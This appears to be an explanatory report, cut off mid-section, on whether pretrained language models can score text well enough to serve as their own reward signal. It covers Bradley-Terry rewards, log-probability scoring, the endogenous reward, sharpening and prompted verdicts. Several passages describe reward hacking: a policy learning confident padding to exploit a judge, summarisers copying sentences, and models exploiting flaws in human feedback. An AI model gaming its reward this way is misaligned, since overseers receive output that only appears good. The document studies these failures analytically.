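# Can pretrained language models judge text well enough to supply their own reward signal?

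## Base models, reward signals and what counts as a label

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually build one in two phases. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict how each passage continues. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Much of post-training depends on judgements that one answer is better than another. People have made many of these judgements so far, but pretraining text is full of people praising, marking and correcting each other's work, so researchers have asked whether the pretrained model could make them instead.

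Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

At each position in a text, training adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that came next slightly more probable. It does this regardless of the text's quality, for muddled essays as well as clear ones.

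A model that has only been pretrained is a base model, and it continues text where an assistant would answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) illustrates this by giving two models the fragment "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both named George W. Bush, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base then continued into other topics, including a gambling law and the calendar for 2009, while Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, added the dates of his two terms and stopped. Lambert describes one view of post-training, called elicitation, in which it draws out ability the base model already has, but expects this to hold only for the lighter recipes.

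The boundary between base and post-trained models has also blurred, because some base models have already been trained on many assistant-style answers. In *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model, the data for the second stage of base training, called midtraining, includes 5.0% instruction data from the Flan collection, 1.1% example answers from Tülu 3, and more than 4% reasoning traces from other models, including Gemini.

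### From human choices to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase a reward, which is a number assigned to each output. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI developed an early version of the usual method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They sampled four continuations of a prompt and paid people to pick the best. They used those picks to train a reward model, a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. Then they had a second copy, the policy, write continuations, scored each one with the reward model, and trained the policy to produce continuations that scored well. Later methods typically start by fine-tuning the base model on example answers, and people mostly compare two responses instead of four.

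With pairs, the standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.9. The gap is 1.1, and sigmoid(1.1) is about 0.75, so the predicted probability that a person will pick A is about 75%. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice. If the person picked A, the loss is 0.29. If the person picked B, the loss is 1.39, and the correction to the scores is three times as large as it would be for A. Scores of 102.0 and 100.9 would give the same prediction because only the gap matters, so this kind of reward ranks answers but has no fixed score that means "good". The formula also doesn't require the choice to come from a person.

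The policy needs a leash. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward, so that the policy really maximised

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, ρ the original language model and β the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move further from the original model's. Without it, the policy can start producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little.

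People want a substitute for human choices partly because they are expensive. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars a prompt, while a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. Human choices are also noisy. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on four-way comparisons of sentiment and of summaries, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Their summarising models learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

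The more serious worry is work that raters cannot check at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that a model can learn to imitate mistakes in human demonstrations or exploit flaws in human feedback. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that near expert level, evaluators may need a model's help even to find the errors.

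### Verdicts in the training text

Predicting text can teach a model to evaluate it because a lot of writing includes judgments of other text. Marked essays have comments in the margin, forum replies point out bugs in earlier answers, and wiki histories keep both the bad sentence and its correction. A model can better predict the words "this step doesn't follow" if it internally represents whether the step follows.

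The order of text can indicate its quality. Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, made up 2% of the training data for *LLaMA* (2023), and the developers sorted the answers under each question from highest score to lowest. Even without seeing the scores, a model could predict such a page slightly better by learning that answers tend to get worse down the page.

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) gives direct evidence that training a model to predict text can produce an evaluative feature. The researchers trained a model to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews, and one of its 4,096 internal units tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.9%. When the researchers held the unit at a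 positive value, the model wrote favourable reviews. However, the unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, which is different from whether the review was good.

Forum votes come closer to judging the text itself. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues turned Stack Exchange and Reddit scores, along with reverted Wikipedia vandalism, into pairs of better and worse texts. An extra round of training on these pairs reduced the number of human comparisons the model needed later, even for summarisation, a task far removed from Stack Exchange. In *WorldPM* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues trained on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. In a smaller test, they trained a separate reward model on each of several forums, using 800,000 pairs for each. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, the Stack Exchange model scored 84.4%,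 the Reddit model 77.0% and the Quora model 69.0%. A model trained only on the mathematics board scored 83.3%, so votes on mathematics answers carry a good deal of information about the quality of answers in general.

These forum experiments trained models directly on the votes, so they show that the information is in the data, but not how much of it a model learns from next-token prediction.

They also show that it matters a lot whose judgments a model learns from. The Reddit model predicted real users' choices between chatbot answers with 55.1% accuracy, not far above chance. Training on votes can also produce plainly bad judgments. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), a model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes scored machine-written answers backed by relevant evidence below irrelevant answers to related questions.

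A base model's training text contains all of these judges, along with paid reviewers, careless graders and angry people. The model's prediction is correct if it matches the judge's verdict, even when the judge is bad. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes models trained on top of Llama-3.1-8B to predict several kinds of verdict, including votes on mathematics answers, reviewers' decisions at the machine-learning conference ICLR, and whether the press picked an item up. These verdicts reflect different standards. In the ICLR data, a repository link counted against a paper. Popular items also appear more often on the web, so a model might predict popularity because the item was in its training data, without assessing the text.

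So the pretrained model probably has many standards available to it, and pretraining does not mark any of them as the one to use.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

The claim that a model can tell good writing from bad can mean that the model contains the relevant information, that someone can elicit this information without labels, or that it stays useful when another model is optimised against it. People often cite evidence for one of these as if it supported the others.

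Presence is the easiest to test. Researchers take examples with known labels, fit a small classifier (a probe) to the model's internal activations, and check it on new examples. Such a probe can establish only presence, because the labels determined which pattern it picked out. Radford and colleagues found their sentiment unit this way, and they needed labelled reviews to identify it among 4,096 units. A high probe score also has to be compared with a baseline. On a large set of Yelp reviews, their full representation reached 95.2%, but a linear classifier that only counted short word sequences reached 95.6%.

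Showing that the judgement can be elicited without labels takes a stricter test. Researchers have to fix the whole procedure before looking at any labels, and use the labels only to grade the result. A fair comparison also includes a ceiling, such as a probe or a prompt that does get the correct labels, to show how much worse the method performs without them. A failure would not prove that the information is missing, since the method might have found some other pattern. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that these methods are most useful where nobody has labels, which is also where a failure can go unnoticed.

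Testing whether a reward signal stays useful under optimisation requires training a policy on it, for long enough that the policy could exploit its flaws, and then evaluating the policy's outputs with a measure that played no part in the training. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor substitute. For example, a judge might pick the better answer 90% of the time and err mainly by favouring confident padding. A policy trained on that judge's scores could learn to write confident padding, and the judge would then be wrong more often than the 10% measured on the benchmark.

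The policy's outputs also drift away from the text the judge was trained on, and a frozen base-model judge is not updated to keep up. Ziegler and colleagues updated their reward model with new human choices as their policy changed. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's outputs.

Benchmark accuracy can also understate how useful a reward is. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), one reward for image captions cut hallucination by 5.1 points on CHAIR, which measures mentions of objects that aren't in the picture, even though the reward was less accurate on a standard reward benchmark than the probe it replaced.

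### What "no labels" can still include

An external label here is a judgement of a particular example by a person, an answer key or another model. Forum votes are external labels when a developer trains on them as pairs, even though they are free, and so are the verdicts of a separate chat model. Constitutional AI, in which a model compares responses against written principles, is label-free only if the judging model was not itself trained on external labels. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes a borderline case, a text reward model that learns to prefer the real continuation of a web page to one taken from another page. Nobody judges the individual examples, but a person chooses which pairs to show the model, and that choice determines what the reward will favour.

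Methods that use no external labels at all can still get a fair amount of help:

- Somebody describes the task. Wen and colleagues, whose algorithm searches for labels that a base model finds mutually predictable, supplied the sentence "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B".
- Somebody chooses the prompt. For their plain prompting baseline, the same researchers used a heavily optimised prompt from earlier work at Anthropic. The prompt that Askell and colleagues describe consists of fourteen conversations with an assistant that is always polite, helpful and accurate, which is a good deal of human guidance.
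- The method may include consistency rules, for instance that two different answers to one problem cannot both be true, or that A cannot beat B while B beats A.
- The dataset may be unusually tidy. Canavan and colleagues note that the usual test sets have as many true items as false ones, contain only questions the model can answer, and lack any feature more conspicuous than truth.
- Researchers may tune the method on a benchmark that has labels. For their probes, Canavan and colleagues picked the layer that worked best on a set of mathematics problems, and used labels to decide which end of the probe's scale meant "true".
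- A model trained on human judgements may give the final grade. Wen and colleagues scored their finished assistant with a production reward model from Anthropic.

Some of this help relies on far more label information than the rest. Deciding which end of a scale means "true" takes one bit, though without it a probe that is right 85% of the time could as easily be wrong 85% of the time. Picking the best of 32 layers adds at most five bits. A dataset with exactly one right and one wrong solution to every problem depends on far more, because somebody had to label every item to build it, even if the method never sees those labels. Real unchecked work will not come in such pairs.

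The task description is hard to object to, since somebody has to say what they want. Yang and colleagues likewise count a system as learning beyond human supervision while people still set its objectives and supply its initial data and tools. Grading the final output with a human-trained model doesn't change the method, but it limits what can be concluded. A high grade shows that the assistant's writing matches the grader's preferences, and the grader may share the blind spots of the people whose judgements trained it.

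## Using the probability of a text as its score

The simplest way to score a response with a base model is to compute the response's probability instead of asking the model for a verdict. Someone writes a prompt that calls for a good response, appends the response, and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability, so zero means certain and large negative numbers mean very unlikely. After the words "Here is a clear and accurate summary of the article", a clear and accurate summary should be more likely than a garbled one. The method needs no human input beyond the wording of the prompt.

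Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, turned this idea into a general method. Their score for a text h is

GPTScore(h) = Σ w_t × log P(h_t | prompt, earlier tokens of h)

where h_t is the token at position t and w_t is its weight, which they kept the same for every token. The prompt holds the source text and names the quality they wanted to measure. For the fluency of a summary it began "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text".

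They tested 19 models, from 80 million to 175 billion parameters, on 37 datasets of summaries, translations, dialogues and descriptions of data, covering 22 qualities such as coherence and relevance. They compared the models' scores with human ratings using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

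On rated summaries, the models averaged between 32 and 41, depending on the quality being judged. For consistency they averaged 41.4, about twice the 20.8 of ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 did better on coverage of the reference's content, with 46.4 against 39.8. Base models did about as well as the rest. For example, GPT-J-6B reached 39.5 on coherence and 42.8 on consistency.

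Naming the quality in the prompt raised the average correlation on summaries by only 0.9 to 2.4 points, so the model's scores mostly agreed with people's as much without it, when the model scored the summary given just the article. Adding worked examples sometimes helped more. For the fluency of translations, the average correlation rose from 10.2 with no instruction to 11.1 with one, and to 16.0 with both an instruction and examples.

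Post-training had erratic effects. OpenAI's text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003 were the same size, and OpenAI had tuned the second on human feedback. On whole dialogues the first averaged 54.3 and the second 13.5, while on summaries the second did better. (Neither was a base model.)

### Deriving a reward from next-token prediction

GPTScore rests on the intuition that a model will give good text a high probability. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) derived a reward mathematically. They call it the endogenous reward and argue that every model trained on next-token prediction already contains one.

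The derivation uses inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Here the behaviour is writing, the state s_h is the prompt plus everything written before position h, and the action a_h is the next token.

Suppose the expert wants a high reward but also likes to keep some variety. Let Q(s, a) be the total the expert can expect from writing token a now and continuing well afterwards, including a bonus for variety. This is a "soft" Q-function, and such an expert picks tokens with probability

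π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / α) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / α)

where the sum runs over every possible next token a′, and α sets how much the expert values variety.

A language model works the same way. It computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, then turns the logits into probabilities with this same formula. Li and colleagues also show that the training objectives match. Finding the Q that best explains the expert's text means maximising, over all the tokens in that text, the sum of

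Q(s, a) − α log Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / α)

This is α times the log-probability of the expert's token, which next-token training maximises. So the trained logits solve the inverse problem, and one can read them as Q-values.

Q includes future reward, so recovering the reward for a single token means subtracting the value of where that token leads. Write V(s) for the value of a state:

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / α)

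Then the reward for one token is

r(s_h, a_h) = Q(s_h, a_h) − V(s_(h+1))

This step is the inverse soft Bellman operator. Taking logarithms in the formula for π gives Q(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s), and substituting that in gives

r(s_h, a_h) = α log π(a_h | s_h) + V(s_h) − V(s_(h+1))

Now add up the rewards over a whole response. The first token's reward subtracts V(s_2) and the second token's adds it back. The same happens at every later position, and the value after the last token is zero. What survives is

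r(response) = α log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for any two responses to that prompt, and the response with the higher total log-probability gets the higher reward. The endogenous reward therefore ranks those responses exactly as an unweighted GPTScore would.

The derivation determines the total reward more precisely than the reward for each token. Adding 5 to every logit at one position changes no probabilities, but it raises V there by 5, which moves 5 points of reward from the previous token to the current one. *LC-ERD* (2026), a later paper whose method builds on this reward, argues that exactly one of the rewards that fit the data has minimal size.

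### Short answers have an advantage

A log-probability is never above zero, so each extra token can only lower the total. For example, a 10-token answer whose tokens average −0.5 totals −5, while a 30-token answer whose tokens average −0.3 totals −9. The longer answer scores lower even though its tokens are more predictable on average. With α at 1, the Bradley-Terry formula converts this gap of 4 into a 98% chance that the short answer is preferred.

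In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 50 responses to a question and kept the one with the highest total log-probability. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on GSM8K, a set of elementary school maths problems, accuracy could fall as they drew more samples, because the rule picked short responses that skipped the working.

The obvious way to correct for length is to divide the total log-probability by the number of tokens, and Huang and colleagues generally saw larger gains when they did. In the example above, this reverses the ranking, because −0.3 is higher than −0.5. But the derivation produces a total, so it doesn't justify using an average. Averaging also introduces a bias toward longer texts, because later tokens tend to be easier to predict. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that in Qwen-2.5-3B, the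 average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth.

Li and colleagues weighted tokens by position instead of using the plain total or the average. The first token had a weight of 1, and the weight shrank by a constant factor at each later position. On their main benchmark the factor was 0.93 and the weight never fell below 0.03, so the first 49 tokens together counted about as much as the next 460. For reinforcement learning the factor was 0.95 with no minimum weight. Half of the weight then falls on roughly the first 14 tokens of a long response. The hundredth token counts 0.6% as much as the first, and the final answer to a maths problem usually comes even later.

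This weighting limits the length penalty, but the value terms no longer cancel. The score then depends partly on the overall level of the logits, which doesn't affect what the model would write. The reported results therefore come from a variant of the reward that Li and colleagues derived.

### What the theorems need

Two theorems connect the endogenous reward to the true one. Both assume that the text came from an expert who was optimal for the true reward, in the soft sense above. Let H be the length of a response, and let ε be the largest difference between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities for any next token in any context.

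By Theorem 1, the probability that response A beats response B changes by at most αHε/2 when it is computed from the endogenous reward instead of the true reward. For a 200-token response with α = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. For the bound to be informative in this case, the model must match the expert to within 1% on every token in every context, including tokens the expert would almost never write.

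Theorem 2 compares how far the original model and a model trained on the endogenous reward can fall short of the expert. Up to constants, the original model's shortfall is at most H²ε and the trained model's is at most Hε. The H² arises because errors compound. After an imitator makes one odd choice, it is in a context the expert never produced, where it is more likely to make another. Both results are upper bounds, so the trained model's smaller bound doesn't guarantee that it will perform better. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy.

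The argument depends mostly on its assumption about the expert. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, states the condition that the training data must be near-optimal expert demonstrations. That is hard to believe of pretraining text, which includes careless grading and muddled essays.

The derivation works for any probability distribution over text, because every such distribution is soft-optimal for some reward, namely α times its own logarithm. A model trained entirely on spam therefore has an endogenous reward too, and that reward favours spam. The mathematics alone cannot show that likely text is good, so that link has to come from the people who wrote the training data.

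If writers repeat a misconception ten times as often as the correct statement, the misconception gets the higher reward. A correct answer can also score too low because there are many ways to word it. Suppose a model puts 60% of its probability on the right answer, spread evenly over twenty phrasings, and 10% on a wrong answer that has one stock phrasing. Each correct response then has a probability of 3% and scores lower than the wrong one.

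There is still a reasonable case for the method. A prompt can narrow down whose writing the model is predicting, and the assumption that likely text is good text is much closer to true for a good textbook than for the web as a whole. In subjects like arithmetic, people who make mistakes often make different ones, while those who get it right agree, so the most likely answer can be better than the typical writer's. But Li and colleagues accept that the reward could also amplify biases and factual errors that the base model learned.

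### Why a second round gains nothing

Li and colleagues show why, even if training on its own reward improves a model, extracting a new reward from the improved model and training again doesn't improve it further. The policy that maximizes log-probability always writes the most likely response. A reward extracted from that policy gives the same response the top score, so the policy is already optimal and more training doesn't change it.

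In practice developers keep the usual penalty, of strength β, on drift from the original model. Huang and colleagues give the best policy for a general reward under such a penalty, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) works out the case where the reward is the model's own log-probability:

π_new(response | prompt) ∝ π(response | prompt)^(1 + 1/β)

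The new policy is the old one raised to a power and rescaled. If three responses have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and β is 1, the power is 2, and the new probabilities are about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Researchers call this sharpening. The order of the responses never changes, so if a wrong answer is the most probable, the model will give it more often. With a penalty, a second round would sharpen the model further instead of leaving it unchanged, but it would still shift probability toward the same response.

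Li and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.01 in their training run. With a plain log-probability reward, that would mean raising the probabilities to the power of 101, which leaves almost nothing but the most likely response.

### Results on preference pairs

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs designed around subtle differences and style. The figures are pairwise accuracies, the percentage of pairs in which the scorer picked the response labelled as better.

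| Scorer | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward, trained | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Prompted verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

The prompted verifier is the same language model answering yes or no to whether a response is good. On average, the endogenous reward scores 5.6 points higher than the verifier and 0.1 points higher than the best trained reward model in the comparison. Its lead over the trained model comes from chat. On maths and code, where a response can be plainly wrong, the endogenous reward is only a little better than guessing, and the Skywork model beats it on both. On the hard pairs, the endogenous reward is at chance and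 8 points behind the verifier.

Some of the baselines also look oddly weak. The verifier scored 36.8% on code, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and another baseline, which rated each response out of ten, scored 15.5%. Ties were probably counted as errors, which would favor a log-probability score because it almost never produces ties.

The larger problem is that the scoring model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B. Post-training changes the probabilities a model gives to responses, so the score can reflect the judgements behind that training. A model that has learned to turn down harmful requests will give refusals high probability, which probably helps with the safety pairs. We therefore can't tell from these results how well a base model's probabilities would do.

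The same researchers tested whether a prompt can steer the reward, using a dataset with different preferences for four professional domains. With the prompt for academia, accuracy was 76.9% on the academic pairs and 52.6% on the entertainment pairs. With the prompt for entertainment, it was 72.1% on entertainment and 30.4% on academia. The prompt mattered far more here than it did for Fu and colleagues' summaries. The entertainment prompt usually reversed the academic preference, as one would expect if the score mostly measured whether a response sounded like the right sort of person.

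### Results from training on it

The reinforcement learning experiment did use a base model. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of competition maths problems and used a frozen copy of the same model to supply the reward. They then graded it on five maths tests, by whether the answers were right:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.0 | 20.4 |
| AMC | 42.3 | 49.4 |
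| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 67.4 |
| Minerva | 12.1 | 22.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.4 | 34.2 |
| Average | 33.0 | 38.8 |

The model improved on all five, and the reward didn't use the answer keys. It's less clear what the model learned. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the original model starts sensibly, then drifts into writing Python code and loses track of the problem, while the trained model gives a short, clean solution. Much of the gain could come from less rambling. They don't report a comparison run with an uninformative reward, which matters because Qwen maths models have also improved under random rewards.

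In other work on sharpening, Huang and colleagues found that picking the most likely of 50 samples beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task they tried, and that correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Fine-tuning Phi3.5-Mini on its own most likely responses raised accuracy by 19% on the MATH problem set and by under 2% on GSM8K, relative to always taking the most probable next token. Nearly all their models were post-trained, and they reported the best checkpoint from each run.

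*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reported that sampling from a base model's probabilities raised to a power could do better than GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, when the model had several attempts at each problem. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried this technique, called power sampling, with a power of 4 on newer models and found much smaller gains. On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 76.0% to 78.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 89.3%. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling did not match the gain from reinforcement learning.

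Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, examined why the technique helps and recreated most of the gains by drawing several responses and picking among them with a suitable score. When they trained a model to match the sharpened distribution directly, which a log-probability reward should lead to, the gains were noisy and appeared only for some models and tasks. The single run by Li and colleagues therefore looks more like a favourable case than a general rule.

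### Too unlikely and too likely

Very improbable text is usually bad, but very probable text is often bad too. A reward based on probability will push a policy towards very probable text.

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) measured how human ratings of text vary with the probability assigned by GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI. The researchers chose 100 continuations across a wide range of likelihoods and had 146 crowdworkers rate them on a five-point scale. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58, then fell. Every continuation was exactly 30 tokens long, so length cannot explain this pattern. One prompt was about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team. A sensible continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one at −14 said that the team was in the thick of its division race and then copied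 the prompt. For another prompt, a continuation at −229 was gibberish.

They called this the likelihood trap. It is easy to miss because 99.5% of ordinary samples in their experiments fell below the turning point. On a benchmark made from such samples, log-probability would look like a decent guide to quality. But reinforcement learning that rewards log-probability would push a policy towards text like the other 0.5%.

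Bad text that gets a high probability is usually repetitive. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) had a model always choose its most probable next token and found that 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) took good texts and added copies of their last four words to the end. Several likelihood-based metrics scored the damaged versions higher, and the repeated phrase became more probable with each copy. This is mainly a problem when the score is the average log-probability per token. Adding any words lowers the total log-probability, so a policy rewarded with the total would drift towards curt answers, while one rewarded with the average would drift towards repetitive ones.

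Newer models fall into loops less easily, and on maths, high likelihood does go with correctness. But *Reasoning with Sampling* notes that maximising likelihood is not necessarily best, even on maths, and suggests raising the model's distribution to an intermediate power. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding* drew 100 answers to each of 1,500 problems from Qwen-2.5-3B and tried to separate right answers from wrong ones with a log-probability cut-off. Raising the cut-off helped up to −2.5, made little difference from there to −1.0, and hurt beyond that. The decline is weaker evidence against high likelihood than it looks, since a strict enough cut-off will reject correct answers under any score. Still, the results support using probability to filter out bad answers rather than maximising it.

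### Why a separate scoring head generalises better

Some reward models use a language model's probabilities even though people have supplied preference labels. They are called implicit reward models, and they score a response by

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the model after training on the labels and π_ref is the model before it. An explicit reward model is the ordinary kind, whose added final layer, or head, scores the language model's internal representation of the whole response. The two can share the same starting model, data and loss. Implicit ones still tend to do worse on new examples, and Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, set out to explain why.

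They first showed that an implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, so having to learn both does not explain why it struggles. They trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit model was right on 99.3% of test pairs, slightly ahead of the explicit one, yet it could not produce a single correct route.

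One proposed explanation is that implicit models learn about particular tokens. When training raises the score of a preferred response, an explicit model also raises the scores of responses with similar internal representations, which usually include paraphrases. An implicit model has to raise the probability of the exact tokens in the response. Because the probabilities at each position sum to one, this lowers the probability of other tokens that would fit, including synonyms. A paraphrase of a good response can therefore end up with a lower score than before.

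In a small experiment, explicit and implicit models were both trained to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both reached 100% accuracy on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit models fell to about 2%, which means they almost always preferred the response that disagreed.

With realistic data the difference was smaller and sometimes reversed. After training on UltraFeedback, a collection of chat preferences, explicit models scored 75.2% on new examples and implicit ones 64.6%. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, the scores were 66.5% and 60.2%. But on maths and code the implicit models scored higher, at 72.0% against 62.1%. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. They also found that explicit models put more distance between the scores of good and bad responses, which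 earlier work had linked to easier reinforcement learning.

The 2% result comes from training on preference labels, so it does not apply directly to a base model without that training. The dependence on exact wording does apply, and Razin and colleagues found that the gap remained when they removed π_ref and used only the log-probability. A reward model with an explicit head is also still partly shaped by its base model. Researchers have traced differences in values between trained reward models to the probabilities of the base models they started from.

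Dividing by a reference model's probability doesn't solve the length problem. *LaSeR* (2025) computed the ratio score for 32 solutions to a competition maths problem, with a reasoning model as π and the base model Qwen2.5-7B as π_ref. Longer solutions tended to score higher. A model's own text is on average more probable under that model than under another, and the difference adds up over the tokens. Wrong solutions to such problems also tend to be longer than right ones, so the bias here favours wrong answers.

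## Asking a base model for a verdict

The probability of a response depends on its length and exact wording as well as its quality. Researchers can avoid much of the effect of length and wording by having the model predict a verdict on the response instead. A base model continues text rather than answering questions, so researchers write a document in which the natural next word is the verdict.

### Making the verdict the next word

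Wen and colleagues used prompts that gave a question, a proposed answer labeled "Claim", and then the words "I think this Claim is". They compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. To compare two responses, they included both in the prompt and used the claim "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B".

Some of the model's probability goes to other words, such as "not" or "probably", so researchers usually rescale the two that matter:

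P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

If "True" has a probability of 0.12 and "False" has 0.08, P(True) is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6. The verdict is one token regardless of the response's length, and a correct answer can get the same "True" however it is worded. Because P(True) scores one response at a time, reinforcement learning can use it directly as a reward.

Another format for pairs ends with "The better response is Response" and compares the probabilities of "A" and "B". The trouble is that a model may lean towards one letter whatever the responses say. So the researcher runs the prompt twice, swapping the responses. Suppose X and Y are two summaries of an article, and the model gives these probabilities:

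| Order | p("A") | p("B") | Rescaled probability that X is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| X shown as A, Y as B | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Y shown as A, X as B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

The average is 0.575, so the model slightly prefers X. Because it favoured "A" both times, it would have picked whichever summary came first if run only once.

Converting the probabilities to log-odds separates the two effects. The log-odds for X, log(P / (1 − P)), are 0.85 in the first order and −0.20 in the second. Their average, 0.32, measures the preference for X, and half their difference, 0.52, measures the pull towards "A", which is stronger here. If the pull is equally strong in both orders, averaging the log-odds removes it completely. The average can also serve as the gap r(X) − r(Y) in the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts it to a 58% chance that X is better.

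Because the document's imagined author may be a poor judge, much of the work in writing these prompts is making that author look competent.

### Early tests on pretrained models

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues tested whether base models could choose the better of two responses. They wrote about 200 comparisons themselves, covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a mixed category, and tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

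They didn't ask these models for a verdict. They scored each response a to a query q by

log [P(a | q) / P(a)]

which is how much the query raises the response's log-probability. A long response is improbable with or without the query, so much of the length penalty cancels. For example, a long response that goes from −52 to −40 beats a short one that goes from −26 to −20, even though the short one is more probable in both cases.

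Larger models were more accurate. Adding the fourteen example conversations raised accuracy and made it increase more with model size. The examples helped even on the harmlessness comparisons, although none of them shows the assistant resisting a harmful request. The models did best on honesty, which the researchers found a bit ironic because the same models made things up when people talked to them. With only about fifty comparisons per category, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of nearly six percentage points.

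A year later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did ask for verdicts in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They used four of Anthropic's pretrained models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They focused mainly on calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a calibrated model assigns 70% to each of a hundred answers, about seventy are correct.

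Kadavath and colleagues started with multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that the model only had to predict a letter. The largest models were well calibrated in this format, and calibration improved with size and with worked examples in the prompt. They stress that the prompt has to list the options before the model answers, so that different wordings of the same answer don't split its probability.

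Multiple choice only requires comparing options, so the next test was whether a model could judge one answer alone. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt accuracy and calibration. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and twenty worked examples didn't fix this. Asking whether a single proposed answer was true or false worked much better. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except when its probabilities were near 0% or 100%, where it was overconfident.

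### Judging its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues then had the models answer questions and judge the answers. The prompt showed the question and the proposed answer, offered "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ended with "The proposed answer is:". They tried this on trivia, arithmetic, missing-word questions, school maths problems and short programs.

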